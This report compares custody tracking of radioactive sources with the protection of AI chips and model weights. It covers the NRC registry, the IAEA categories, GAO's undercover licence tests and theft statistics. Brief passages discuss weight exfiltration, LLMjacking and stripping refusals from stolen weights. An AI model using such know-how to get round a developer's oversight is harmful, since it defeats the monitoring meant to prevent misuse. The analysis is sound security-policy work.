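# Tracking and securing model weights and advanced AI chips against theft

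## What custody tracking is and what it assumes

Custody tracking means keeping a continuous record of who holds each item of some dangerous or valuable kind, and where. Governments apply it to certain dual-use items, which have civilian uses but can also cause serious harm or serve military ends. Strong radioactive sources, which hospitals and factories use every day, are a well-developed case. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks them from manufacture or import to disposal or export. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Protection and Security of Radiation Sources* reports more than 77,000 of these sources, held by about 1,400 licensees.

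AI chips and model weights are newer kinds of object that now raise a similar worry. An AI chip is a processor, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), built for training and running large AI models. Model weights are a file of learned numbers that, together with the code to run it, makes up a trained AI model. Whether the methods that account for a capsule of caesium can also account for a chip or a file depends on what kind of thing each is, and on an assumption that always holds for solid objects and so doesn't need to be stated for them.

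### Radioactive sources

A radioactive source is radioactive material, usually sealed in a capsule, used in medicine, industry or research. The capsule keeps the material in but lets the radiation out, and it measures from a few millimetres to several centimetres, according to *What are Radioactive Sources?* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety and security standards for such material. Until the 1950s users had only natural materials such as radium-226. Nuclear facilities and accelerators now produce caesium-137, cobalt-60 and other isotopes in quantity. Doctors treat tumours with them, road builders measure the moisture in soil, and inspectors look for flaws in welded pipes. Most sources sit inside a larger, heavily shielded machine, but a source outside its machine can look like a harmless piece of metal.

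The equipment is expensive, though no more so than other hospital machinery. A caesium irradiator, which treats blood before transfusion, cost $200,000 to $350,000 in a market survey by the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021). Replacing the cobalt-60 in a radiosurgery unit cost a median of roughly $700,000 to $850,000, according to older NRC figures. Recovering and disposing of a caesium research irradiator cost $110,000 to $125,000 in 2009 dollars, according to the same figures. An old source is therefore a liability to its owner, which may partly explain why, as the IAEA (2019) warns, the risk of losing control over a source rises at the end of its useful life.

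States guard radioactive sources so closely because they fear a dirty bomb, not because of these prices. A dirty bomb, or radiological dispersal device, spreads radioactive material over an area that people then have to leave or clean. The National Academies suggest that the losses from one could reach billions or even trillions of dollars, and add that there is no plausible way to estimate the probability of such an attack. *Securing U.S. Radioactive Sources*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that the damage would still be far less than a nuclear weapon's. The article says that only a small fraction of the millions of sources in use worldwide are strong enough to cause serious harm to health in a dirty bomb, but that this is still tens of thousands of sources. Registries concentrate on these stronger sources. The IAEA ranks sources by danger, and the American registry covers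 the top two categories.

The NRC knows of no specific, credible threat against radioactive sources, but accidents have killed people who did not know what they had found. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, an abandoned caesium-137 source from a cancer-treatment machine caused four deaths and widespread contamination, according to a historical summary presented at CIRMS (2026), an American council on radiation measurement.

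### AI chips

A current AI chip is a package of several parts. Nvidia's B200, for example, joins two pieces of processor silicon, each about 800 square millimetres, to 192 gigabytes of fast memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimated that such a module costs $5,700 to $7,300 to make, according to gentic.news. The estimate includes the silicon, memory, packaging and units that fail in assembly, but excludes research, software and the cost of selling. The selling price is less certain. Gentic.news gives a reported $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, while the consultancy IntuitionLabs estimates $30,000 to $50,000.

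A company that loses a crate of chips loses costly merchandise, but a state worries more about what the new holder will compute with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists computing power as one of the three main inputs to modern AI, alongside data and algorithms. Large models need a great deal of it. An earlier RAND report on protecting model weights (2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one chip running for a year. Chips that reach a military or country excluded by an export licence can therefore help it build models it could not otherwise have built.

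The computing power is also sold separately from the chip, to customers who rent chips by the hour and never see them. Contract prices for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, were $2.83 an hour in February 2026, down from $6.62 in late 2023, according to tracking data that IntuitionLabs reports. At the lower price, a year of uninterrupted use costs about $25,000. That is nearly as much as the chip itself, since a board of eight H100s sells for about $215,000, or $27,000 a chip.

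### Model weights

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would fill a 2.8-terabyte file, small enough to fit on a single large hard drive.

The file is valuable because training a model is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running a trained model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and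 write. At that price, someone who already had the weights could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the reported cost of training GPT-4.

Companies fear the theft of weights because, for many of them, the trained model is the entire product. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, notes that a competitor who obtained the model could offer it to customers at negligible marginal cost. Governments worry about losing their national lead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage.

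Both are concerned about misuse. A developer that runs a closed model on its own machines can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and ban accounts. It can't do any of this when someone runs the weights on private hardware, and that person can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on a model whose weights are public are "effectively meaningless". The same would be true of stolen weights. RAND leaves models with published weights, such as Moonshot's, out of its analysis because there is nothing left to steal.

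How often model weights are stolen is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two statements are compatible if leaks are not counted as thefts. Both cover only cases that have become public.

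Weights are suited to record-keeping because they are discrete: a company can keep them on a few secured servers and put them on a list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast them with the know-how behind a model, which would be hard to inventory because it is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### The five steps of a custody system

Custody systems differ in detail from one kind of item to another, but they share five steps.

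1. Identify each item. The manufacturer or the regulator gives it a unique number, so that a record can refer to this capsule and no other.
2. Register its holder. A registry is a central list of individually identified items and their present holders. It normally goes together with a licence, since the regulator has to know who may hold such an item at all.
3. Record every transfer. Sender and receiver each report the handover. If they never miss one, the result is a chain of custody: an unbroken record of who held the item, where and when, from manufacture to disposal.
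4. Reconcile the record with the stock. At set intervals the holder compares the registry with what is actually on the premises.
5. Report and recover what is missing. The holder tells the authorities, who search for the item and warn anyone in danger from it.

Each step depends on the ones before it. A holder who counts ten capsules cannot tell whether they are the right ten unless the capsules are numbered. If one is missing, the holder needs a record of transfers to know whether it was returned to its supplier. Reconciliation is also of little use if nobody has a duty to act on the result.

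The United States created its registry of radioactive sources because of the fear of dirty bombs. A working group of the NRC and the Department of Energy, set up in July 2002, recommended a web-based system in which licence holders would promptly record transfers. Congress made national tracking mandatory in 2005, and about 1,300 licence holders began reporting in January 2009, according to the NRC. Two companion databases let a seller check the buyer's licence before handing over a source. The IAEA's Code of Conduct, which its board approved in 2003, encourages states to control sources from production to disposal but does not legally bind them.

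### One item, one place

All five steps assume that an item is in only one place at a time. If a thief takes an item, the holder no longer has it and can discover the loss by counting what remains.

Suppose a hospital store has a shelf of ten capsules, numbered 1 to 10, and a registry that lists the same ten numbers. At night someone takes capsule 7. At the next reconciliation, the storekeeper finds nine capsules and crosses their numbers off the list, which leaves number 7. If *R* is the set of items that the registry assigns to a holder and *S* is the set that the holder actually finds, the missing items are *R* \ *S*, the items in *R* that are not in *S*. In this example, *R* \ *S* is {7}. The storekeeper can discover the loss this way even if nobody saw the thief and no alarm went off.

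The method has weaknesses even here. The storekeeper learns of the theft only at the next count, which may be months away. A thief who leaves a dummy capsule engraved with a 7 will deceive anyone who only reads numbers, so a careful check includes a radiation detector. More frequent and more thorough counts reduce these weaknesses, because the stolen capsule is physically missing from the shelf. If the police recover capsule 7, it goes back on the shelf, *S* again equals *R*, and the thief is left with nothing.

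Now suppose a server holds one file of model weights, with one entry in the registry, and an intruder copies the file to a machine elsewhere. At the next reconciliation, the administrator finds the file in place, with the same name and size. Its cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's whole content that changes if even one number is altered, also matches, because copying doesn't alter the file. *R* \ *S* is empty, and would stay empty even if the administrator repeated the comparison every minute. The second copy is in neither set, because nobody registered it and it is not on the server.

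Any evidence of this theft lies outside the inventory, for instance in a log of who opened the file or in outgoing network traffic. If the police seize the intruder's machine, they recover one copy, but they cannot know from the seizure alone whether others exist.

### Theft, loss, diversion, copying and unauthorised use

Everyday speech puts several different events under the word "theft". For custody purposes they need separate names, because they leave different traces.

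In the strict sense, theft means that someone takes an item and its holder no longer has it. In a loss, the holder no longer has the item or no longer knows where it is, but nobody has necessarily taken it. The IAEA's term "orphan source", for a radioactive source outside regulatory control, covers stolen and lost sources as well as abandoned or misplaced ones. The difference between theft and loss matters a good deal to an investigator, though not to a passer-by who picks up the source.

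Diversion is the movement of a lawfully bought item to a user or place its licence does not allow. The registered holder often takes part and so does not want to report it. The paperwork for the original sale can be genuine.

When people in the AI field talk about stolen weights, they nearly always mean that someone has copied the weights and left the original in place. The technical term is exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the system that holds it.

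In unauthorised use, someone uses the item for their own purposes without removing it. A common form in 2026 is "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen login credentials to run large language models at the account holder's expense. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations.

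One intrusion can combine several of these. Fireworks AI, the company in Greig's article, runs AI models for other businesses. In October 2026 intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own workload on them, which is unauthorised use. After its two breaches that month, the company also acknowledged an "impact" on customers' datasets and "incomplete models", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. It is unclear from the statement whether the intruders took those models, which would be copying.

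The table sets out which of the five events can befall each item.

| | Theft | Loss | Diversion | Copying | Unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on the spot |
| AI chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | The design, not the object | Yes, also from afar |
| Model weights | Only with the drive that holds them | Yes, when staff lose track of a copy | Yes, when a licensed recipient passes them on | Yes | Yes, also from afar |

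A radioactive source cannot be copied, because a second capsule needs fresh radioactive material from a reactor or an accelerator. Someone who copies the design files for a B200 chip still has to find a manufacturer able to make one. A thief can steal weights in the strict sense only by taking a physical drive, and even then the owner loses the model only if that drive held the sole copy.

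## How radioactive sources are registered and tracked

The IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* ranks sources in five categories and recommends that every member state keep a registry of at least the top two. The IAEA's 2005 safety guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, describes the method behind the categories.

### The five categories

A source's category depends on the ratio *A*/*D*. *A* is the source's activity, the number of its atoms that decay each second, measured in becquerels. Strong sources have activities of several terabecquerels (TBq), or several trillion decays per second. *D* is the activity at which a source of the same isotope could severely injure someone if it were not controlled, for instance if someone found it and carried it in a pocket or broke it open. *D* differs between isotopes because they emit different kinds and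 energies of radiation.

Severe injury here covers only burns, organ damage and deaths that follow reliably from a high enough dose. *D* does not account for cancers that may appear years later or the cost of cleaning a contaminated street.

| Category | *A*/*D* | Danger to someone who handles the unshielded source | In the US registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Permanent injury likely after a few minutes | Yes |
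| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Permanent injury possible within minutes to hours | Yes |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Permanent injury possible within hours | No |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Permanent injury unlikely | No |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | Permanent injury very unlikely | No |

Being close to an unshielded Category 1 source for a few minutes to an hour would probably be fatal, according to the NRC's *Categories of radiation sources*.

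A small blood irradiator could plausibly contain a 40 TBq caesium-137 source. *Sealed source category and the 'D' value*, a training page by the consultancy Ionactive, uses a *D* value of 0.1 TBq for caesium-137. The ratio of the source's activity to *D* is 40 / 0.1 = 400, which puts it in Category 2.

An iridium-192 source of 4 TBq, of the kind that inspectors use to X-ray welds, also belongs in Category 2. *D* for iridium-192 is 0.08 TBq, so the ratio is 4 / 0.08 = 50. But iridium-192 decays quickly. Its activity halves every 73.8 days, and the source leaves Category 2 once the activity drops below 10*D*, or 0.8 TBq. With *T* as the half-life, this happens after

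*t* = *T* × log₂(*A* / 10*D*) = 73.8 × log₂(4 / 0.8) ≈ 171 days.

The caesium source, with a half-life of about 30 years, would take about 160 years to fall below the same limit. The American registry calculates this decay automatically. When a source drops below Category 2, the software removes it from the holder's active list and notifies the holder, but keeps the old data. Some holders calculate the decay themselves using a slightly different half-life and get a different activity, which raises many questions at the yearly check, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System*.

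American security rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Category 1 and Category 2 Radioactive Materials*, set a combined limit because several weak sources can add up to a strong one. The holder divides the total activity of each isotope by that isotope's Category 2 threshold and adds the ratios. If the sum reaches 1, the holder must protect the whole collection as Category 2 material. For example, three caesium sources of 0.4 TBq each are individually in Category 3 (*A*/*D* = 4), but their total of 1.2 TBq exceeds the Category 2 threshold of 1 TBq.

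The combined limit applies only if a thief could reach all the material by breaching a single barrier. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found oil-well survey companies that stored enough americium-241 in one place to reach Category 1 or 2, but the stricter rules did not apply because the containers were locked separately. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the NRC reviewed its definition in 2016 and left it unchanged. The registry lists a source only if that source reaches the threshold by itself, regardless of what is stored with it.

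### From manufacture to disposal

The American registry is the National Source Tracking System (NSTS), whose legal basis is federal regulation 10 CFR 20.2207. Congress had allowed holders seven days to report a change of possession, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered that too long. Its final rule, published in November 2006, set the deadline at the close of the next business day. Forty states regulate most radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC, and they impose the same duties on their licence holders.

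The manufacturer of the 40 TBq caesium source would give it a unique serial number and report that number with the source's make, model, isotope, activity and date of manufacture. When shipping the source to a hospital, the manufacturer would also report the hospital's name and licence number, the shipping date and the expected arrival date. The hospital would then report the receipt and name the sender, so that the software could match the two reports. If the receipt was not reported when expected, the software would alert regulators, who would investigate.

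This matching is the strongest part of the design because two parties report the same shipment independently. If a shipment never arrives, the manufacturer cannot hide the loss by declaring that it left.

The hospital registers the serial number of the source rather than that of the irradiator that houses it, because the two are usually separated at the end of the source's life. The hospital may then return the source to a manufacturer, who takes it apart and recovers the caesium. The manufacturer reports the disassembly, and tracking ends. If a manufacturer instead puts a decayed source back into a reactor to make it radioactive again, the source keeps its serial number and the manufacturer reports its new activity.

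The hospital can also send a source to a burial site. It reports this as a transfer and includes the waste manifest and container numbers. The site operator then reports the date and method of disposal. To avoid needless exposure to radiation, the operator does not open the container, so the record of burial relies on the sender's declaration of what is inside. The registry treats disposal and disassembly as permanent, but export, loss and theft as reversible, because the source may come back.

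Every January, each holder compares its registry entries with its own inventory, including the model and serial number of every source. It must correct any differences and confirm by 31 January that the data are right. At other times of the year, it must correct any error within five business days of discovering it. The final rule covers ordinary mistakes such as a missed receipt, a wrong model number or a mistyped serial number.

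Reporting takes licence holders little time. In *Information Collection* (2026), a Federal Register notice from April, the NRC estimated that 977 holders send it 17,825 reports a year and spend 2,181 hours on them, or about 18 reports per holder and seven minutes per report. According to the NRC, roughly 1,300 holders began reporting in January 2009, and the notice does not explain the difference.

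### Declared transactions and actual positions

The registry contains what licence holders have declared, and it cannot detect where a capsule is. It records transfers between authorised holders but does not track shipments in real time, as GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) points out. It does not record the route or the vehicle.

Many movements don't have to be reported. A company that inspects welds can take an iridium source from one temporary job site to the next, even across a state line, without reporting it as long as the source remains in its possession. The same applies to moves between two buildings on one licence, although the NRC encourages holders to update the address for long moves. The registry may therefore list a source in the company's storeroom while it is in a truck several hundred kilometres away. A manufacturer that ships a new source directly to a job site must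 report the shipment because possession changes.

For the January reconciliation, the holder may compare the registry with its existing inventory instead of doing a new physical count. The NRC relies on other rules to require physical counts every three, six or twelve months, depending on the licence.

Between counts, a separate set of security rules, known as Part 37, protects the stronger sources. Holders of Category 1 material must be able to immediately detect any attempt to remove it. Holders of Category 2 material must confirm at least once a week that it is still there, by a physical check, a tamper-indicating seal, ordinary use or some other means. The NRC introduced the weekly check mainly because of insiders, who can get past the locks and may have months to conceal a theft.

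The agency now proposes to abolish this requirement. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) argues that workers handle many Category 2 sources every day and would soon notice if one were missing, and that holders must already monitor for unauthorised removal. The first argument is convincing for a weld-inspection source in regular use, but weaker for one left in a storeroom because its owner no longer needs it. The proposal would also drop the separate duty to maintain and test alarms, on the ground that faults show up in normal operation. Together, the changes would make the security of an idle source depend more on its alarm while removing a scheduled test of that alarm. The NRC planned to publish the final version on 31 March 2027, according to a rulemaking timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

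The registry is more useful once somebody finds a capsule, because the authorities can use the serial number to look up the last declared holder. Holders can see only their own entries, and state regulators can see only those of their own licence holders, but all government agencies can see the entries for lost and stolen sources. The public has no access because a list of addresses would help thieves.

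### Checking the buyer's licence

A licence for radioactive material states which isotopes a company may have and how much of each. Licences have traditionally been paper documents, and a registry of holders is of little use if anyone can become a holder with a forged one. The NRC therefore built two databases alongside the registry. The Web-Based Licensing System, which opened in 2012, stores licences, including images of every Category 1 and 2 licence in the country. The License Verification System followed in 2013 and combines those licences with the holdings in the registry.

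Before transferring Category 1 or 2 material, a seller must check the buyer's licence in the verification system or with the regulator that issued it. This catches forged licences because the seller doesn't rely on the buyer's copy. The check is not fully automatic because, according to NRC officials GAO interviewed, licences are too complex for a program to determine reliably whether another source would put the buyer's holdings over its limit.

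Sellers of Category 3 material have easier options. They may accept a copy of the buyer's licence or the buyer's written certification that it has one. The law provides for contacting the regulator only if no other method is available or if sellers want to confirm what they have received. Sellers could not always use the database, because by 2024 only 13 of the 39 states that then regulated their own licence holders had entered their Category 3 licences, according to GAO.

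### GAO's undercover tests

GAO has tested these controls three times with invented companies. *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* (Woodward, GAO, 2017) describes the 2007 test, in which investigators set up two fictitious businesses and obtained a genuine NRC licence for a Category 4 quantity. They then altered the licence and used it to get sellers to commit to supplying a dangerous quantity. The NRC adopted the three recommendations that followed, but GAO later concluded that the NRC had not implemented one of them properly.

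In the test GAO published in 2016, investigators applied for Category 3 licences in the names of three companies. They did nothing to make the premises look like a working business. Two applications failed, but in the third, an official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining important parts of their story, according to Exchange Monitor. The investigators again altered a genuine licence, and sellers agreed to supply enough Category 3 material to make up a Category 2 quantity.

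The NRC had learned of this test in October 2015. It told Congress that it wrote to the states about visiting applicants before licensing them and gave state inspectors more training. In January 2019 it issued guidance that explained which applicants count as unknown and gave inspectors questions to ask about applicants' security. GAO accepted that the guidance addressed its recommendation on site visits. But the NRC did not require sellers to verify Category 3 licences.

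For the 2022 report, the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one, and sent copies to two American sellers. Each seller invoiced them, took payment and shipped a Category 3 quantity. The parcels arrived in November 2021 and March 2022, and the investigators refused them at delivery so that the material went straight back. GAO warned that a real buyer might combine such purchases to accumulate a Category 2 quantity without facing the stricter checks.

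A foreign seller was more careful and called the state regulator about the forged licence, although American rules did not require it to. The regulator recognised the forgery and told the FBI, which contacted GAO. The investigators then gave up the purchase, and the seller lost the sale.

The 2022 purchases show how easily a seller can accept a false document when it doesn't have to check. They don't show that the verification system fails, because GAO deliberately avoided Category 1 and 2 orders, for which a check is compulsory. The 2016 test exposed a different weakness. Once a regulator has licensed a sham company, the licence is genuine, and a verification system would confirm it. The system could catch later alterations to the licence, but only a proper inspection of the company can prevent the regulator from licensing it by mistake.

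The NRC began drafting a rule on Category 3 verification in December 2021, and its staff submitted a draft a year later. In March 2024 the agency announced that its commissioners had split 2–2, with the fifth seat vacant, so the proposal lapsed. GAO recorded no further action as of March 2026. The NRC has also postponed work on QR codes and digital tokens that would make licences harder to forge, so it can modernise the verification system first. It planned to resume testing between July and September 2026 and to finish by March 2027.

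### The dispute over Category 3

Critics of the present rules want Category 3 sources added to the registry, which the NRC's staff recommended in 2009 and the commissioners rejected by another 2–2 vote. They also want sellers to be required to verify Category 3 licences, the measure that failed in 2024.

The NRC's main objection is that the risk does not justify the cost. In 2017 its staff estimated that adding Category 3 sources and licences to the databases would cost the NRC, the states and industry about $11 million initially and $1.7 million a year afterwards, in 2023 dollars. The agency regards a dirty bomb as unlikely and points out that holders of Category 3 sources must already lock them up, keep an inventory and submit to inspections. In 2022 a federal task force on source security found no significant gaps that agencies were not already addressing. GAO replies that the NRC chairs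 this task force, and that the same sentence has appeared in every task force report since 2006, including those that preceded successful undercover tests.

GAO estimates that including Category 3 would cost about $27 million over ten years. It compares this with the $24 billion to $30 billion in damage that Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, estimates a single dirty bomb would cause. On these figures, the measure would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such attack in ten years by about 0.1 percentage points. The National Academies see no plausible way to estimate the probability of an attack, so it is unclear whether the measure would achieve this. Still, the required reduction is small, and the NRC's staff never compared the costs with the benefits, because their 2017 analysis put a figure only on the costs.

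The agencies also disagree about what counts as harm. When the NRC sets security rules, it considers prompt deaths and direct injuries from radiation, the same effects that determine *D*. Experts whom GAO convened thought these effects were a poor measure of the harm from a dirty bomb, because even a large source would probably cause few such deaths or injuries. Most of the damage would come from evacuation, cleanup and lost business.

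An accident in Seattle shows that even a Category 4 quantity can cause costly damage. In May 2019 a contractor damaged a caesium source at the University of Washington's Harborview Medical Center and released about 1.25 curies (0.046 TBq). That amount has an *A*/*D* ratio below 0.5, which puts it in Category 4. The building stayed closed until April 2021, more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move, and the accident cost $156 million in total. This supports GAO's point about economic damage, but it is poor evidence for a larger registry. Nobody had lost track of the source, and a registry that included Category 3 would still omit quantities as small as the one released.

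The case for verification is stronger than the case for tracking. A phone call to the regulator would very probably have stopped both purchases in 2022 before anything was shipped, as it stopped the foreign one. With tracking alone, the sellers would have reported the shipments by the next business day, and an unknown licence number or a missing receipt might then have exposed the buyer, but only after the parcel had left. Tracking would help more with old sources whose owners go out of business. GAO recommended tracking again in 2023 partly because companies in boom-and-bust trades such as oil-well surveying may abandon or lose sources they no longer need.

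The European Union already requires records of Category 3 sources. Its radiation protection directive, 2013/59/Euratom, defines a "high-activity sealed source" as one whose activity is at least *D*, a tenth of the American tracking threshold. Holders must record the location and transfers of each such source, and national authorities keep their own records. A 0.4 TBq caesium source, which the American registry omits, would therefore be on record in any member state.

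## What happens when a radioactive source is lost or stolen

The registry can show that a capsule is missing, but people still have to find it. In the United States, the holder must telephone the authorities and later send a written report describing what happened and what is being done to recover the material. The government may also notify other countries.

A holder may notice the loss of a source at a stock count or a weekly security check, when an alarm sounds, or when a delivery fails to arrive. The legal deadlines for reporting it start then, however long the source has been gone. If a thief takes a Category 3 source the day after a six-monthly count, the holder may not notice for almost half a year, because the weekly check does not apply to that category. The holder would still meet the deadline by telephoning on the day of the next count.

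### The call to the regulator and the police

The general rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*, uses a list that sets a small base quantity for each isotope. The holder must telephone the NRC immediately if at least 1,000 times the base quantity is missing and people outside the controlled area could be exposed to radiation. If the amount is smaller but still more than 10 times the base quantity, the holder has 30 days to look for the material and must then report whatever is still missing.

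For caesium-137 the base quantity is 10 microcuries, so the duty to call immediately can begin at a thousand times that, 10 millicuries (0.00037 TBq). The American registry starts at 1 TBq, about 2,700 times more, so it omits many sources that the reporting duty covers.

The holder must also report a loss of control within a day if someone could receive a radiation dose of more than 0.05 sievert, the American annual limit for a radiation worker, within 24 hours. If the dose could reach 0.25 sievert, the holder must report immediately.

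The Part 37 security rules cover the stronger sources, Categories 1 and 2. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of events* rule for fixed sites, a holder who finds that an intruder has stolen or tried to steal this material must call the local police first and then the NRC. The call to the NRC must come within four hours of the discovery, but it must not delay the police response. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of events* rule for shipments sets separate deadlines, which are in the table.

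| What the holder discovers | Call to the police | Call to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or attempted theft of Category 1 or 2 material by an intruder at a site | Immediately | As soon as possible, at most 4 hours after discovery |
| Category 1 shipment lost or missing | Within 1 hour | Within 1 hour |
| Category 2 shipment lost or missing | No deadline in this rule | Within 4 hours, and again if it is still missing after 24 hours |
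| Theft or attempted theft of a Category 1 shipment | As soon as possible | As soon as possible after the police |
| Theft or attempted theft of a Category 2 shipment | No deadline in this rule | As soon as possible |
| Other missing material, at least 1,000 times the base quantity, with possible public exposure | No deadline in this rule | Immediately |
| Other missing material, more than 10 times the base quantity | No deadline in this rule | Within 30 days, if still missing |

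### Shipments that do not arrive

The one-hour and four-hour limits start when the shipper determines that a shipment is lost or missing. That could take days if nobody were expecting the parcel, so Part 37 also regulates how soon the shipper notices.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of category 1 and category 2 quantities*, a control centre must continuously monitor the position of a Category 1 road shipment and have a plan ready in case the vehicle leaves its authorised route. If the shipment goes missing, the shipper must call the police force responsible for its last confirmed location.

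Category 2 material can travel with an ordinary carrier if the carrier has a proven package tracking system, keeps the parcel under constant control or surveillance and requires a signature on delivery. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preplanning and coordination of shipment of category 1 or category 2 quantities*, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a "no-later-than arrival time". If the parcel has not arrived by then, the receiver must tell the sender, and the two must investigate immediately. If the parcel is delayed, the sender must give the receiver a new time. If the parcel is stolen, its absence alone therefore does not trigger an investigation until the agreed time.

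### The written report

The holder must then send a written report within 30 days of the telephone call. Under the general rule, it must describe the missing material, the circumstances of the loss and any radiation doses that people may have received. It must also state where the material is or probably went, what it has done to recover the material and how it will prevent another loss. If the holder later learns something substantial, it must report that within 30 days.

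Searchers use the source's probable whereabouts to decide where to look. A gauge lost in demolition rubble may be in a landfill or a steelworks, while one that disappeared with a pickup truck may still be in the back. Part 37 also requires the shipper to notify the NRC as soon as possible when it recovers a lost shipment, and to notify the police as well if the material is Category 1. Otherwise, the authorities might keep searching for a source that has already been recovered.

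### Notice to other states

A stolen source can cross a border, or turn up years later in a load of scrap metal in another country. The IAEA runs two separate systems that governments use to tell each other about such cases. One is a secure website for emergencies, which national contact points can use at any hour. The other is the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), which the IAEA has run since 1995 to collect and analyse incidents.

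The database covers theft, loss, smuggling, illegal disposal and the discovery of material that nobody had reported missing. It also includes frauds in which the seller offers harmless material as radioactive. Each participating state appoints an official who gathers information from the regulator, police, customs and other bodies and sends it to the IAEA. Companies and hospitals do not report to the database directly. Participation is voluntary, and joining does not commit a state to report anything, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023).

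The guidelines encourage states to report within 24 hours if possible, but acknowledge that this rarely happens. The reporting official must first collect and verify the facts and get permission to release them. These delays do not necessarily slow a search, because the IAEA did not design the database as an alarm system, but they make the database less useful to a border guard who might be looking at the stolen source today.

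A report has two parts. Part 1 gives the date, the place, the type of incident, the material and whether the authorities have recovered it, and Part 2 describes what happened. Participating states normally receive both, but the reporting state can withhold Part 2 if it is sensitive. International organisations such as Interpol receive only Part 1. States that have not joined may send reports but cannot read any. The public sees only totals, in the IAEA's annual factsheet.

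Sharing the reports can help recover a source. When police seize an unidentified capsule, an official in their country can compare its markings or photographs with those in other states' reports, then ask the official in the country it seems to have come from about it. Gredinger and Kancsar add in *Missing or Stolen?*, an article in the IAEA's own magazine, that the reports sometimes allow investigators to link related cases.

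### How many thefts, and how many recoveries

States reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA's database between 1993 and 2025. The IAEA considers 359 of them connected, or probably connected, with trafficking or malicious use. The intent is unknown in 1,120 cases, and the remaining 3,147 were probably unrelated to trafficking or malicious use, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Many of those 3,147 cases began when someone found a source in scrap metal or shipped one without the right papers.

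Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730 incidents. Almost 55% of them took place during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. About 4% of the reported thefts turned out to involve trafficking, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). When a motive was established, it was usually money. A thief may steal a gauge because it looks expensive or because the metal can be sold for scrap.

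The IAEA's figure of "about 400 incidents" must be the number of all transport thefts, since 55% of 730 is about 400. More than 59% of these ended without recovery, which is roughly 240. The IAEA's press release of 23 March 2026, which Energy Jobline's *IAEA Database* (2026) reprinted, gives the 400 figure directly after the 59% figure, so a reader could conclude that 400 stolen consignments are still missing. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) first repeated the confusing figures and later replaced them with "in many cases".

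Even 240 may be too high, because the figure depends on states correcting their old reports. According to an IAEA factsheet (2019), most incidents with Category 4 and 5 sources have no follow-up report confirming recovery. Some of those sources are certainly still missing, but others may have been recovered without anyone telling the IAEA. The IAEA describes the recovery rate for Categories 1 to 3 as high and attributes this to the authorities' efforts.

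Data for 2024 fit this pattern. Of the 20 thefts reported that year, 18 involved Category 4 or 5 sources, and ten of these sources were still missing at the time of the report, according to a summary by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The authorities had recovered the Category 2 and 3 sources taken in the other two thefts. However, the summary also mentions a strong source, of Category 2, that was still missing when the state reported the case, in which intent was undetermined.

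### What under-reporting does to the figures

Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incident in 2025. The other 111 may have had nothing to report, but a country with thousands of sources and no reported losses for years probably has a reporting problem. According to the IAEA's guidelines, incidents can stay out of the database because police share an investigation only with the courts, so the official responsible for reporting never hears of it, or because national law classifies the information.

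The totals are therefore minimums, and changes from year to year are hard to interpret. The number of reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to states reporting older incidents. A jump in 2006 and 2007 came from one state that changed its reporting practice. Reports of stray material increased between 2003 and 2005 as countries installed more radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards, which would raise the number of reports even if the number of stray sources stayed the same.

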